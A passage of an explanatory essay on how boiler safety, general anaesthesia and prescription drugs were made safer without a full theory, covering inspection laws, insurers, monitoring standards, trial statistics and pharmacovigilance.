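They also tested fusible alloys, which French law required in steamboat boilers. The alloy was supposed to melt when the boiler became too hot, and so raise an alarm or let out steam. But steam pressure squeezed out some of the alloy's ingredients, and what remained gave less protection. Bache solved this by enclosing the alloy in a metal tube, which exposed it to the heat but not the pressure. A second group measured how heat changed the strength of iron, steel and copper.

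None of this amounted to a full theory of boilers. Leveson says engineers did not understand how steam forms in a boiler until well after the middle of the century. But the experiments ruled out exotic causes, which directed attention to things that builders and crews could control, such as the strength of the metal and the water level.

The results spread slowly. The report appeared in the Institute's journal, but only 500 separate copies were printed, and few people on the rivers knew of it. In 1849 the Commissioner of Patents included long abstracts of it in his own report and had 10,000 copies printed. Langlois and colleagues suggest that practical people began to understand the subject at that point.

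### The Acts of 1838 and 1852

The Institute recommended regulation, but Congress did not act until the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati in April 1838 and killed at least 150 people. The Steamboat Act of 1838 required every steamboat's boilers to be inspected twice a year but set no criteria for the inspections. The inspector's only pay for this work was a $5 fee from the owner for each inspection, so he had little reason to fail anyone. Inspectors usually just looked at the boiler, which could not show whether it was strong enough. The Act also made an explosion evidence of negligence in court, but few victims sued, partly because the typical owner could not afford to pay damages.

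The Act of 1852 created a federal Steamboat Inspection Service, paid for by the government. Its inspectors licensed engineers and pilots, and the law required an adequate water supply, stamped boiler iron and a safety valve in a locked case. Inspectors had to give each boiler a *hydrostatic test* every year, filling it with water and raising the pressure to one and a half times the working limit. Water barely compresses, so a weak boiler leaks or splits during the test without exploding.

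An inspector can use this kind of test without knowing why boilers fail, because it judges a boiler by its performance, much as researchers judge a drug in a clinical trial. If the boiler holds 165 psi on the day of the test and its working limit is 110 psi, it must lose at least a third of its strength before the working pressure can burst it. Relying on the test means assuming that the boiler will not lose that much strength in a year and that the crew will respect the limit.

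A boiler could weaken after its test, and boats could exceed the legal pressure limit. Marten describes boilers that corroded to a dangerous thinness in less than two years under a covering of ashes. Langlois and colleagues give the legal maximum as 110 psi, as does a letter in Scientific American written as the law took effect. Bernhardt gives 150 psi and says that boats often ignored the limit and that 175 to 200 psi was usual on the rivers. At those pressures, a boiler tested at 165 psi would have been working above its test pressure.

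### Whether the laws made boilers safer

The historian John Burke argued in 1966 that an unregulated system had failed and that increasingly enlightened federal laws fixed it. Leveson, who draws on Burke, says that the first laws did not reduce explosions but that the Act of 1852 corrected the problem on steamboats.

Langlois and colleagues doubted that the unregulated system was failing, because nobody had compared the deaths with the amount of travel. They used estimates that traffic on the western rivers grew from about 50 million person-miles in 1825 to 2.8 billion in 1860, where a person-mile is one passenger or crew member travelling one mile. Deaths from explosions fell from 1.15 per million person-miles in 1830 to 0.04 in 1860.

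Since 1830 was much the worst year, that comparison exaggerates the trend. Averages of the annual rates over longer periods are more informative:

| Period | Explosions per million person-miles | Deaths per million person-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1825–31 | 0.048 | 0.34 |
| 1832–38 | 0.021 | 0.23 |
| 1839–45 | 0.010 | 0.08 |
| 1846–52 | 0.008 | 0.10 |
| 1853–60 | 0.002 | 0.03 |

Explosions per mile more than halved before the first federal law could have had much effect, but traffic grew so quickly that deaths still rose. Multiplying the rates by the traffic gives about 64 deaths a year in 1839–45 and about 158 a year in 1846–52. The public was right that more people were dying, even though travel had become much safer per mile since the 1820s.

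To separate the effects of the laws from the general trend, Langlois and colleagues ran a regression on the annual rates that controlled for the passage of time, the average age of the boats and how crowded they were. After 1852, explosions were about 65% lower than these factors would predict, and deaths about 83% lower. The 1838 Act had no statistically significant effect. It may still have had some effect, because there are only 36 years of data and explosions halved after 1838, though the regression attributes that fall to a decline already under way. The weakness of the Act's inspections is a better reason to doubt that it worked.

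The effect of the 1852 Act is harder to dismiss, but boiler equipment was also improving at about the same time. In the years just before the Act, many boats adopted the "doctor pump", which fed water to the boiler even when the boat had stopped. Glass water gauges became practical around 1850, and wrought iron replaced the more brittle cast iron in boiler ends. Langlois and colleagues tested whether the drop fit other dates for the law. The effect disappeared when they used 1848 or 1850, and was weaker when they used 1854 or 1856. This makes it less likely that the gradual spread of better equipment explains the drop, though it can't rule out changes that came at the same time as the law.

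The size of the effect is also uncertain. Langlois and colleagues project that without the law, explosions would have been more than four times as common in 1853 but less than twice as common by 1860. Bernhardt reports that Denault's own thesis, a year earlier, concluded that nobody could show the Inspection Service had reduced the rate of deaths and injuries. Langlois and colleagues suggest that federal research may have done more for safety than regulation. This is plausible, but their regression has no measure of research, so it cannot support the comparison.

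### Inspectors and insurers

On land, the best evidence that inspection worked comes from Britain. Fressoz estimates that in the 1860s about 6 in every 10,000 boilers exploded each year in both Britain and France. At that rate, a mill owner with ten boilers could expect one explosion about every 170 years, so he could neglect them for his whole career and never learn that this was dangerous. An insurer with 10,000 boilers would see several explosions a year and could look for what they had in common.

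British manufacturers wanted to avoid government regulation, and in 1854 a group in Manchester founded an association that inspected its members' boilers. It attracted few members. In 1859 its chief engineer left to help found an insurance company, which covered more than 10,000 boilers by 1865. The company charged 17 shillings a year per boiler for inspection and only 3 shillings for insurance. Insurers made five visits a year, including one to examine the inside of the boiler, and recorded how corrosion was progressing.

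About 2 in 10,000 boilers under insurers' inspection exploded each year, a third of the general rate. Careful owners may have been more likely to buy insurance, so inspection may not explain the whole difference. But total explosions in Britain also fell during the 1870s as insurance spread, even though the country was using more steam.

In 1905, by Leveson's figures, boiler explosions killed 14 people in Britain and 383 in the United States. She attributes the British improvement to high standards that were finally enforced late in the nineteenth century. Fressoz dates the first British regulations for industrial boilers only to 1902, so private inspectors probably did most of that earlier enforcement. The 1905 totals don't adjust for the number of boilers in each country. For 1882–92, Fressoz gives 20 explosions and 29 deaths per 10,000 boilers in the United States, compared with 4.9 explosions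 and 2.4 deaths in the United Kingdom. Many American boilers were cheap machines in remote sawmills, which inspectors seldom saw, and the main American boiler insurer, founded in 1867, had trouble finding customers.

### Rules that builders could follow without a theory

France regulated boilers in 1823, before any had exploded there. It had only about 200 steam engines, so the government could set rules without making thousands of owners replace their equipment. In 1828 officials issued a formula for the minimum thickness of a boiler's wall:

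$$t=0.018\,d\,(n-1)+3$$

Here *t* is the thickness in millimetres, *d* is the diameter in centimetres and *n* is the working pressure in atmospheres. A boiler 1 metre across, working at 5 atmospheres, needed walls at least 10.2 millimetres thick.

There is some simple mechanics in the formula. Steam at a pressure *p* above that of the outside air pushes the two halves of a cylinder apart with a force of *pd* for each unit of length. Two walls of thickness *t* resist it, so the stress in the metal is

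$$\sigma=\frac{pd}{2t}$$

To keep the stress constant, the wall thickness must grow in proportion to both pressure and diameter, as it does in the first part of the formula. The extra 3 millimetres were presumably for wear, which the French engineers were keen to allow for. They wanted walls about ten times as strong as the working pressure required. A boilermaker could use the formula without knowing any of this, just by putting in the pressure and the diameter.

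Other rules came more directly from accidents. Marten describes how a crack could run the whole length of a boiler if its seams formed one continuous line, so builders learned to stagger them. Long internal tubes collapsed under pressure until builders added strengthening rings. Marten compares accident records to legal precedents. A construction code collects such lessons so that builders and owners can avoid failures they have never seen and could not explain. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published its rules for stationary boilers in 1914. According to Farm Collector, the code bars boilers with overlapping seams from high-pressure service after 20 years, because cracks in those seams grow slowly.

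A code can also preserve a mistake. French rules required one of the safety valves to be locked so that workers could not tamper with it. An industrial society in Mulhouse refused to comply fully, because nobody could check whether a locked valve had stuck. The US Treasury promoted the Evans Safety Guard, which used a fusible alloy to warn of overheating, and had it installed on hundreds of steamboats by 1855. Bernhardt finds that it apparently did not work well. Engineers called it "humbug", and it had gone out of use by the early 1860s.

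The French formula for plate thickness did not account for corrosion or the quality of the iron, and state engineers inspected boilers only once a year, from the outside. Thicker plates were also not always safer. In 1866 the U.S. Congress set a maximum thickness of three-tenths of an inch for new steamboat boilers heated from the outside, presumably because thick plates overheat next to a fire.

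British manufacturers had warned that fixed standards would hold back invention. Fressoz finds little sign of this. He thinks the French formula may even have encouraged the water-tube boiler, in which the water runs through narrow tubes. The formula based the required wall thickness on diameter, so narrow tubes could have thin walls.

Leveson wrote her history as a warning to software engineers. She argued that software engineering lagged behind computer hardware just as boilers had lagged behind engines, and that programmers relied on safety techniques nobody had properly tested. She recommended simple designs, experiments to find out which techniques work, and minimum standards of competence. She contrasted a Canadian nuclear shutdown system of about 6,000 lines of code, which engineers could check thoroughly, with a British one of 100,000 lines. She also warned that badly written standards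 could increase risk or shift responsibility from manufacturers to the government. She thought the stakes were higher than with steam, because computers were beginning to control systems in which even a few accidents could be disastrous.

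## General anaesthesia

In general anaesthesia, a doctor uses drugs to make a patient unconscious so that they feel nothing during surgery. More than 300 million people a year receive it, according to *Windows to Consciousness*, a recent review of how it works. An anaesthetist can watch the drug take effect and withdraw it before it does lasting harm, whereas a steamboat's crew usually had no warning before a boiler exploded. Of the technologies that people use without a full theory, anaesthesia probably comes closest to meeting all five conditions. Even so, it seems to have killed roughly one in every 1,500 to 2,000 patients for much of its first century.

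### What researchers know about the mechanism

The first theory, from around 1900, was that anaesthetics act by dissolving in the fatty membranes of nerve cells. Researchers later turned to proteins in those membranes, especially the channels that let charged particles in and out, and more recently to circuits that connect different parts of the brain. *Neural Circuit Mechanisms of General Anaesthesia Induction*, another recent review, reports that drugs with different molecular targets all disrupt connections between the frontal and parietal regions of the cortex. This may be the common route to unconsciousness. It is still unclear which molecular targets matter most, or how drugs that differ so much produce similar states.

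### How an anaesthetist keeps one patient safe

The anaesthetist begins with a measured dose, set either as the percentage of vapour in the gas the patient breathes or as the rate at which a pump delivers a drug into a vein. During the operation the anaesthetist monitors the patient's breathing, blood oxygen, heart rhythm and blood pressure. If one of these starts to go wrong, the anaesthetist can reduce the dose within seconds and, if necessary, breathe for the patient with a bag or a ventilator. At the end the anaesthetist stops the drug and the patient wakes up.

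The drug's effect is reversible, but a brain that goes without oxygen for several minutes may never recover. The anaesthetist has to notice the lack of oxygen and correct it before then.

Of the five conditions, anaesthesia meets stable units least well, because patients differ so much. *Perioperative and anaesthetic-related mortality in developed and developing countries* (Bainbridge, Martin and colleagues, 2012) pooled 87 studies covering more than 21 million anaesthetics. Deaths from any cause around the time of surgery ranged from 557 per million among the fittest patients to more than 270,000 per million among the sickest. Most of that difference must come from illness and surgery, but it shows that one patient's safe operation is little evidence that the next patient will be safe. Continuous feedback makes up for some of this, because the anaesthetist can adjust the dose to each patient.

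A failure in anaesthesia normally endangers one patient, but a fault in shared equipment, such as a hospital's oxygen pipeline, can affect several operating theatres at once.

### Chloroform and John Snow

Surgeons began using ether in 1846, and many soon switched to chloroform, largely because ether smelled so strong. On 28 January 1848, a 15-year-old girl named Hannah Greener inhaled chloroform near Newcastle for an operation on a toenail. She died within two minutes of the start. Her doctor had nothing to monitor her with except perhaps a finger on her pulse (Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation newsletter, 1999).

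In 1851, John Snow, the London doctor better known for his work on cholera, listed 13 such reported deaths in *On the Administration of Chloroform*. In ten, the patient had breathed the chloroform from a handkerchief or napkin, and in nine of those a qualified doctor had given it. Two patients had used an inhaler, neither with a doctor in charge, and one report did not mention the method. Snow blamed the handkerchief, but the count could not establish this by itself because he did not know how many patients in total had breathed chloroform that way. If most had, most of the deaths would have involved a handkerchief even if it was no more dangerous than an inhaler.

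His animal experiments were better evidence. *The Cause and Prevention of Death from Chloroform* (1852), which records a medical society's discussion of his work, describes dogs, cats and rabbits breathing the vapour until they died. At a strength of 3 to 5%, death usually took 10 to 15 minutes, and the heart kept beating for about a minute after breathing stopped. At 8% or more, the animals died suddenly, and breathing and heartbeat generally stopped together.

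The strength of the vapour therefore determined whether doctors were warned in time to act. If it was weak, a doctor who saw the breathing fail had time to remove the chloroform and start artificial respiration, but if it was strong, the first sign of trouble could be a stopped heart. This is why Snow told doctors to watch the breathing and the eyes rather than rely on the pulse, which would continue until it was too late to act.

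By March 1858 Snow had records of 50 deaths from chloroform. In *The recent death from chloroform at Bristol*, he put the proper strength at 4 to 5% and thought that the patients who died had probably breathed at least 8 to 10%. Nobody had measured what they breathed, so he inferred this from animal experiments and the suddenness of the deaths.

Snow offered two ways to control the dose. His inhaler used absorbent paper and valves to regulate the mixture of vapour and air, but the user had to allow for the weather, because chloroform evaporates faster in July than in January. For doctors who did not want to study the subject, he suggested mixing the chloroform with an equal measure of alcohol before pouring it on a sponge. At 60°F, 100 cubic inches of air can take up 14 cubic inches of pure chloroform's vapour, which gives a maximum strength of

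$$\frac{14}{100+14}\approx 12\%$$

From the diluted mixture, the same air takes up only 8 cubic inches:

$$\frac{8}{100+8}\approx 7.4\%$$

This is still above the strength he recommended, but air passing over a sponge rarely becomes saturated. At that temperature, even a careless doctor would have struggled to reach the strength that killed without warning.

Other doctors blamed the deaths on some peculiarity in the patient. Snow replied that 11 of the 50 people who died (22%) had inhaled chloroform before without ill effects, and he doubted that more than 22% of all chloroform patients had taken it more than once. If so, people who had already tolerated the drug were as likely to die as anyone else. The argument relies on a guess, though a reasonable one, about how common repeat use was.

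### A century of slow progress

Few doctors knew how often chloroform killed. Andrews, a doctor who visited London's hospitals, complained in *Ratio of Deaths from Chloroform* (1867) that most surgeons there thought the risk hardly worth considering. When pressed, they cited a handbook that put it at 1 death in 17,000. German surgeons later counted 17 deaths in 32,723 uses of chloroform, or 1 in 1,925 (*Report of the Collective Investigation Committee on Anæsthesia*, 1895). At that rate, a surgeon who used it 100 times a year could expect one death about every 19 years, so he, like the mill owner with ten boilers, would see too few failures to learn the risk.

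Beecher and Todd's *A study of the deaths associated with anesthesia and surgery* (1954) covered 599,548 patients at ten American university hospitals between 1948 and 1952. They reviewed 7,977 deaths and attributed one death per 1,560 patients to anaesthesia. They estimated that anaesthesia killed 2.4 times as many people as polio in 1952.

This rate is no better than the German one for chloroform. The two counts used different methods, and surgeons in 1950 may have attempted harder operations on sicker patients, so anaesthetists could have improved a good deal without it showing in the totals. But anaesthesia had offered fast feedback and a reversible drug from the beginning, and these had not been enough to make it safe.

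### The Harvard monitoring standards

In the early 1980s, anaesthetists made up 3% of the doctors on the faculty of Harvard's nine teaching hospitals but accounted for about 12% of malpractice payouts. Eichhorn chaired a committee that reviewed every anaesthesia claim from 1976 to 1984 (Eichhorn, 2024, *APSF 2023 Pierce Memorial Lecture Relates Anesthesia Monitoring and Technology*). Most of the catastrophic accidents involved a breathing problem that nobody had recognised. Harvard adopted mandatory standards on 1 July 1985, and the American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA) adopted a national version in October 1986.

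The ASA's first rule required a qualified person to stay in the room throughout. In *ASA 1986 Monitoring Standards Launched New Era of Care, Improved Patient Safety*, Eichhorn (2020) recalls that some practitioners still left patients on a ventilator while they took a break. The rules also required an oxygen analyser, an alarm that sounded if the ventilator became disconnected, a continuous display of the heart's rhythm, and blood pressure and heart rate readings at least every five minutes.

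Two newer devices, the pulse oximeter and the capnograph, were optional at first. The oximeter shines light through the skin to estimate how much oxygen the blood is carrying. The capnograph measures carbon dioxide in the breath, which quickly shows when a breathing tube is in the gullet instead of the windpipe. The ASA made oximetry standard in 1989 and capnography later.

Eichhorn counted 11 major accidents caused solely by anaesthesia among about a million relatively healthy patients at the Harvard hospitals between 1976 and 1988. He judged that better monitoring would have prevented eight. Only one accident came after Harvard's monitoring standards took effect, but Islam and Auerbach, in *The Impact Of Intraoperative Monitoring On Patient Safety*, point out that the difference was not statistically significant. If operations were spread evenly over the period, about a quarter of them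 took place under the standards. By a rough calculation, 11 accidents scattered at random would leave no more than one in that quarter about 20% of the time. Harvard also adopted the standards after a bad run of accidents, and a bad run is likely to be followed by a better one even if nothing changes.

Eichhorn reports that a later review of more patients found a more than fivefold reduction. He relies most on insurance premiums, which fell by 66% for Harvard's anaesthetists between 1986 and 1991, because insurers would not have cut their prices without a financial reason. The premiums are good evidence that claims became rarer or cheaper, but not of why they did. Eichhorn also helped write the standards he is defending.

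### How far mortality has fallen

Bainbridge and colleagues pooled figures for deaths due solely to anaesthesia, per million anaesthetics. They classed countries by the UN's Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy.

| Period | More developed countries | Less developed countries |
|---|---|---|
| Before the 1970s | 357 | no data |
| 1970s–80s | 32 | 101 |
| 1990s–2000s | 25 | 141 |

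In the more developed countries, about 98% of the fall had happened by the 1970s–80s. That period includes a few years after the standards were introduced, so they may have contributed a little, but most of the improvement must have had other causes. Better training and safer drugs are the obvious candidates. The rise in less developed countries is within the margin of error, but their rate in the later period was more than five times that of the more developed countries.

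More recent figures are lower. *Safety of anaesthesia* (2024), a review by the Australian and New Zealand College of Anaesthetists (ANZCA), counted 164 anaesthesia-related deaths in about 10.5 million anaesthetics in Australia from 2018 to 2020, or 1 in 64,000. Only 30 of these deaths were due to anaesthesia alone, or about 1 in 350,000 anaesthetics. The count leaves out Victoria and the Australian Capital Territory, and ANZCA accepts that local committees may miss some deaths. Cardiac arrests are more common than these deaths. The Association of Anaesthetists' *National analysis shows that 1 in 3000 patients experience cardiac arrest* reports 881 arrests in the UK in a year with 2.71 million anaesthetics.

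### The pulse oximetry trials

If faster feedback saves lives, adding a pulse oximeter should reduce deaths. *Pulse oximetry for perioperative monitoring* (Pedersen, Nicholson and colleagues, 2014) reviewed five randomised trials with 22,992 patients. The largest, run in Denmark, assigned 20,802 surgical patients to monitoring with or without an oximeter.

Staff with an oximeter detected low blood oxygen in 7.9% of patients, compared with 0.4% for staff without one, and gave more oxygen. Yet 10% of the monitored patients had complications, compared with 9.4% of the others, and 1.1% died in hospital, compared with 1.0%. A smaller trial of 1,219 patients recovering from heart or chest surgery also found no difference in deaths, although fewer of the monitored patients returned to intensive care with lung problems.

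The Danish trial was large enough to have probably detected a fall in complications from 9.5% to 8%. It was far too small to detect a fall in deaths caused by anaesthesia. Only seven deaths were possibly of this kind, three with the oximeter and four without, or about 1 in 3,000 patients. For an 80% chance of detecting a change from a rate *p*₁ to a rate *p*₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs roughly

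$$n\approx\frac{7.84\,(p_1+p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

patients when both rates are small. To detect a halving from 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 6,000, *n* is about 141,000, and the Danish trial had just over 10,000 in each group. At 25 deaths per million, each group would need almost 1.9 million.

The trial also did not compare monitoring with no monitoring, because anaesthetists were watching the patients in both groups. *Practical current issues in perioperative patient safety* (Eichhorn, 2013) argues that safety first improved because behaviour changed, and that the devices then made the new behaviour more effective. If this is right, the trial tested the devices but not the more important change in behaviour. That view is hard to test, because no ethics committee would approve leaving a group of patients unwatched.

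In the Danish trial, 18% of anaesthetists said that an oximeter had helped them avoid a serious event, and 80% felt more secure using one. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that correcting a moderate drop in oxygen usually makes no difference to the patient. An anaesthetist who corrects one may therefore remember rescuing a patient who would have been fine anyway. Using oximeters is still reasonable because they are cheap and nearly harmless, but nobody has shown how many deaths they prevent.

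### Harms that come later

All this feedback stops soon after the patient wakes up. At the 1852 discussion of Snow's work, a doctor named Crisp asked what chloroform eventually did to the people who took it, and said it would take 15,000 or 20,000 cases to find out.

Halothane, an anaesthetic introduced in the 1950s, showed why he was right to worry. It caused severe liver damage in very roughly one in tens of thousands of patients. The damage appeared days after an anaesthetic that had seemed to go perfectly, when the patient had left the anaesthetist's care, and it could be mistaken for viral hepatitis. An anaesthetist might see one case in a career, or none. The risk was higher for people who had received halothane before, apparently because the first dose could prime the immune system. A patient who had been given halothane safely once could therefore not be assumed safe the next time,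 and the earlier dose could even contribute to the damage.

The delay is even longer for possible effects on infants' brains. Experiments on young animals raised concern that anaesthetics kill developing nerve cells, but *Therapeutic Values of General Anesthetics* reports that the same class of drugs seems to harm nerve cells in some studies and protect them in others.

In GAS, the main trial in humans, researchers randomly assigned 722 infants who needed hernia repairs to either general anaesthesia with the vapour sevoflurane or regional anaesthesia, which numbs the lower body and leaves the child awake. At age five, the average IQ was about 99 in both groups. The difference was 0.2 points (95% confidence interval about −2.6 to 3.1), so the trial ruled out all but a small average effect on IQ. Recruitment began in 2007, and researchers reported this result in 2019.

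The typical infant in the trial spent slightly less than an hour under general anaesthesia. Some children need much longer operations, or several of them. Researchers don't know which of a drug's molecular targets might cause the damage, so they cannot work out from the one-hour result whether four hours would be safe.

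## Prescription drugs with unknown mechanisms

An anaesthetist stays with the patient for as long as the drug is acting, but most people take their prescription drugs at home, sometimes for years, with nobody watching for the first sign of harm. Feedback has to come from trials before a drug goes on sale and from reports of harm afterwards, both of which are much slower than a monitor in an operating theatre.

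### What regulators ask for

Under US law, a company must show that its drug is safe for its intended use and has the claimed effect. *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), explains how the agency applies this standard. All drugs have adverse effects, so "safe" means that the benefits outweigh the risks when people follow the label. The company does not have to explain how the drug works, but if it doesn't know, it must state this on the label, under FDA's *Clinical Pharmacology Section of Labeling for Human Prescription Drug and Biological Products* (2016).

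Some drugs have unknown mechanisms partly because of how companies search for new drugs. Some companies choose a protein involved in a disease and look for a substance that acts on it. Others test many substances on cells or animals and keep those with a useful effect. According to *Non-clinical studies required for new drug development*, companies using this second approach may work out the mechanism later, during clinical trials, or never. Doctors were using the diabetes drug metformin by the late 1950s, but *Computational analyses of mechanism of action (MoA)* still describes its mechanism as unclear.

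In *Identifying mechanism-of-action targets for drugs and probes* (2012), Gregori-Puigjané and colleagues estimated that about 7% of approved drugs had no known target and up to 18% lacked a well-defined mechanism. Researchers have found more targets since. *Exploring DrugCentral*, which describes a public database, counts 1,905 drugs with a documented protein target. But a researcher can know which protein an antidepressant binds to without knowing why this relieves depression.

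### Lithium

Psychiatrists have used lithium to treat bipolar disorder since 1949. *The Mechanisms of Lithium Action* (Sakrajda and Rybakowski, 2025) reviews about a dozen possible mechanisms, including effects on the immune system, the body clock and the transport of salts across cell membranes, but none is generally accepted.

Lithium's mechanism may still be unknown partly because the drug acts at about a million times the concentration of one that binds to a specific receptor. *At 75 Years, Is Lithium the Gold Standard in Bipolar Disorder?* suggests that lithium therefore affects so many systems that researchers may never separate its main effect from its side effects. Bipolar disorder may also be several diseases, with lithium working differently in each.

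Lithium is poisonous at doses not far above the useful ones. In 1949 several Americans died after using lithium chloride as a substitute for table salt. Doctors now usually aim for a blood concentration of about 0.6 to 1.0 millimoles per litre, and signs of poisoning become common above about 1.5. They can't keep a patient within these limits by fixing the number of tablets, because the kidneys remove lithium at different speeds in different people. Once the level has settled, the average concentration *C* is

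$$C=\frac{R}{CL}$$

where *R* is the rate at which the patient takes lithium and *CL*, the clearance, is the volume of blood that the kidneys clear of it in a given time. If clearance falls by a third, *C* rises by half, which takes a patient from 1.0 to 1.5 without any change in the tablets. Dehydration can do this, and so can ibuprofen.

Doctors therefore measure the lithium in a patient's blood about 12 hours after the last dose, weekly at first and then every few months, and adjust the dose. They can keep the level near 0.8 mmol/L without knowing why that concentration helps and 2.0 is toxic. The test combines an empirical rule with a good measuring instrument, rather like a boiler's pressure limit and gauge.

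Keeping lithium in the blood within a set range is an incomplete safeguard, because the drug acts in the brain. *Lithium Therapeutic Functions* reports that the concentration there is about half that in the blood and varies between individuals. A patient whose blood level has always been in range can also develop thyroid or kidney trouble after years of treatment. Doctors check for these problems separately, and they know to do so only because earlier patients were harmed.

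### What makes a dose repeatable

A trial is evidence about the tablets in a pharmacy only if they match the tablets in the trial. The US Code of Federal Regulations' *Adequate and well-controlled studies* (2008) therefore requires researchers to standardise the test drug's identity, strength, quality, purity and dosage form for the trial's results to count. The FDA can also refuse to approve a drug if the company's manufacturing controls are too weak to preserve these properties.

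The manufacturer tests samples from each batch to check that they contain the right substance in the right amount, without harmful impurities. Each batch has a number, so the company can recall a faulty batch and leave the rest on sale.

Dried foxglove leaf was harder for doctors to use for heart failure than standard tablets, because leaves vary in strength and the useful dose is close to the fatal one. An amount of leaf that had helped one patient might kill the next. With tablets of consistent strength, doctors could use what they learned from earlier patients to choose doses for later ones.

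Standardisation also means that if a drug has a hidden fault, every tablet has it. One tablet harms at most one person, but a company may sell a billion before anyone notices the fault.

### How random allocation measures an effect

Patients often get better or worse without treatment, they may feel better because they expect to, and hopeful doctors may see improvement that isn't there. Comparing people who chose a drug with people who did not can also mislead, because the two groups may have differed from the start.

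In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the drug, so the groups differ only by luck in age, diet, genes and everything else, including things nobody has thought to measure. If neither patients nor doctors know who is taking the drug, their hopes affect both groups equally.

Suppose researchers give a drug to 1,500 patients and a dummy tablet to another 1,500. If 26% of the first group recover and 20% of the second, the estimated effect is 6 percentage points. The standard error, which measures how much this difference would typically vary by luck, is

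$$\sqrt{\frac{0.26\times0.74}{1500}+\frac{0.20\times0.80}{1500}}\approx 0.015$$

or 1.5 points. The difference is almost four times as large, so luck is a poor explanation. The calculation contains nothing about biology. It also gives only an average effect in the kind of patient who joined the trial.

A theory still affects how much anyone should trust a positive result. Let π be the probability, before the trial, that the drug works, and α the chance that a useless drug passes. The *power* is the chance that a drug that does work passes. The share of positive results that are false is then

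$$\frac{\alpha(1-\pi)}{\alpha(1-\pi)+\text{power}\times\pi}$$

In trials with the usual α of 0.025 and a power of 0.9, about 3% of positive results are false if half of the drugs tested work, but 20% are false if only a tenth do. Requiring success in two independent trials cuts that 20% to under 1%. This is why the FDA warns that a single trial at the usual threshold may not be enough when scientists understand the disease and the drug's mechanism poorly. More trials can make up for the missing theory, at least in showing whether a drug works.

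### What a trial of 3,000 patients cannot see

Safety is harder to establish. By the rule of three, a trial of 3,000 patients can rule out only reactions more common than about 1 in 1,000, or 1 in 500 if half of them took a placebo. The Hospitalist reports that most of the main trials behind FDA approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less.

Suppose a drug causes a fatal reaction in 1 patient in 10,000. Even if all 3,000 patients in a trial take it, the chance of seeing no case is 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 74%. If a million people later use the drug, about 100 of them will die from the reaction.

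The trial also provides no evidence about patients it left out. Researchers have often excluded pregnant women, frail people and those who take several other drugs, all of whom may receive the drug once it is on sale.

An increase in a common illness is harder to notice than a rare reaction. Suppose that 1% of patients would have a heart attack within a year anyway and the drug raises this to 1.5%. With 1,500 patients in each group, we would expect about 15 heart attacks without the drug and 22 or 23 with it. The rule of three does not apply because the count is not zero. Chance alone often produces a gap of that size, so the trial would miss the effect roughly three times in four. Among a million users, the drug would cause 5,000 extra heart attacks a year.

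### Three disasters and the laws that followed

Sulfanilamide was an effective treatment for bacterial infections, and patients had taken it as tablets and powder. In 1937 an American company made a liquid version, Elixir Sulfanilamide, by dissolving the drug in diethylene glycol, which is sweet and poisonous. The company checked the flavour and appearance but not the toxicity, and no law required a toxicity test. More than 100 people died, many of them children.

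The stable unit condition failed in this case because the drug's good record belonged to a different product with the same active ingredient. Feedback was fast by comparison, and within weeks FDA staff had tracked down most of the remaining bottles. The agency could legally seize them only because the word "elixir" implied that the product contained alcohol, which it did not. In 1938 Congress passed an Act that required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

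From 1957 to 1961, a West German company sold thalidomide as a sedative, and pregnant women took it for morning sickness. In early pregnancy, even a small amount could stop a baby's limbs from forming. An estimated 10,000 or more children were born with such injuries, and many died.

No one had properly tested thalidomide in pregnancy. The harm was also slow to detect, because it affected the baby rather than the patient and wasn't visible until birth, many months later. Doctors in Germany and Australia made the connection in 1961, and the manufacturer withdrew the drug that November. It was never on general sale in the United States, because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, had kept asking for better safety data.

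The US responded with the 1962 amendments, best known for requiring proof that a drug works. This was an odd response to thalidomide, which did work as a sedative, but it closed a gap in the 1938 Act, which covered only safety. Under that Act, the FDA had to let a drug called Lutrexin onto the market even though it had told the maker that its studies did not justify its claims (*Weinberger v. Hynson, Wescott & Dunning, Inc.*, U.S. Supreme Court, 1973). The amendments also gave the FDA more control over human trials.

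In 1998 the FDA approved thalidomide for a complication of leprosy, with strict rules to prevent pregnancy. Doctors brought the drug back without knowing how it worked, by restricting who could take it. Researchers did not identify the protein it binds to until 2010.

**Rofecoxib, 1999–2004.** Merck sold rofecoxib (Vioxx) as a painkiller that was gentler on the stomach. In a trial reported in 2000, patients who took it had more heart attacks than patients on naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen had protected the heart. In 2004 another trial found about twice as many heart attacks and strokes with rofecoxib as with a placebo, and Merck withdrew the drug.

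Merck's painkiller was pure, the dose was fixed and tens of millions of people had taken it, so medicine had plenty of experience to learn from. But the feedback was not visible, because a doctor whose 65-year-old patient has a heart attack has no particular reason to suspect a painkiller. Merck's defence also shows that a plausible but untested mechanism can delay action. In 2007 Congress gave the FDA the power to order safety studies and label changes after approval, and told it to build a system for searching health records for signs of harm.

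### How pharmacovigilance works

Doctors, patients and companies send regulators reports of suspected drug reactions. These are called spontaneous reports because nobody is systematically following the patients. People taking a drug can fall ill for many other reasons, so one report proves little. Analysts therefore look for combinations of drug and illness that are reported unusually often.

A common measure is the *proportional reporting ratio*. Suppose that a regulator has 1,000 reports about a drug, of which 40 mention liver failure, and 100,000 reports about all other drugs, of which 1,000 do. The ratio is

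$$\frac{40/1000}{1000/100000}=4$$

A high ratio is a *signal*, a reason to investigate. *Regulatory challenges and current policy for cardiotoxicity detection in oncology drug development* cites a ratio of 8.43 for ribociclib and a disturbance of the heart's electrical rhythm, based on US reports on a group of breast cancer drugs. This does not mean that ribociclib makes the disturbance 8.43 times as likely, because the regulator knows how many people reported a problem but not how many took the drug, and a news story can produce a rush of reports.

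Most adverse drug reactions never reach the regulator. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) pooled 37 studies from 12 countries that had looked for reactions directly and then checked how many appeared in the official system. The median share missing was 94%. Even for serious reactions, it was 80% in studies of general practice and 95% in studies of hospitals. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian count of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, in which the skin comes away in sheets. Only 4% were in the national system, although doctors can hardly overlook this reaction.

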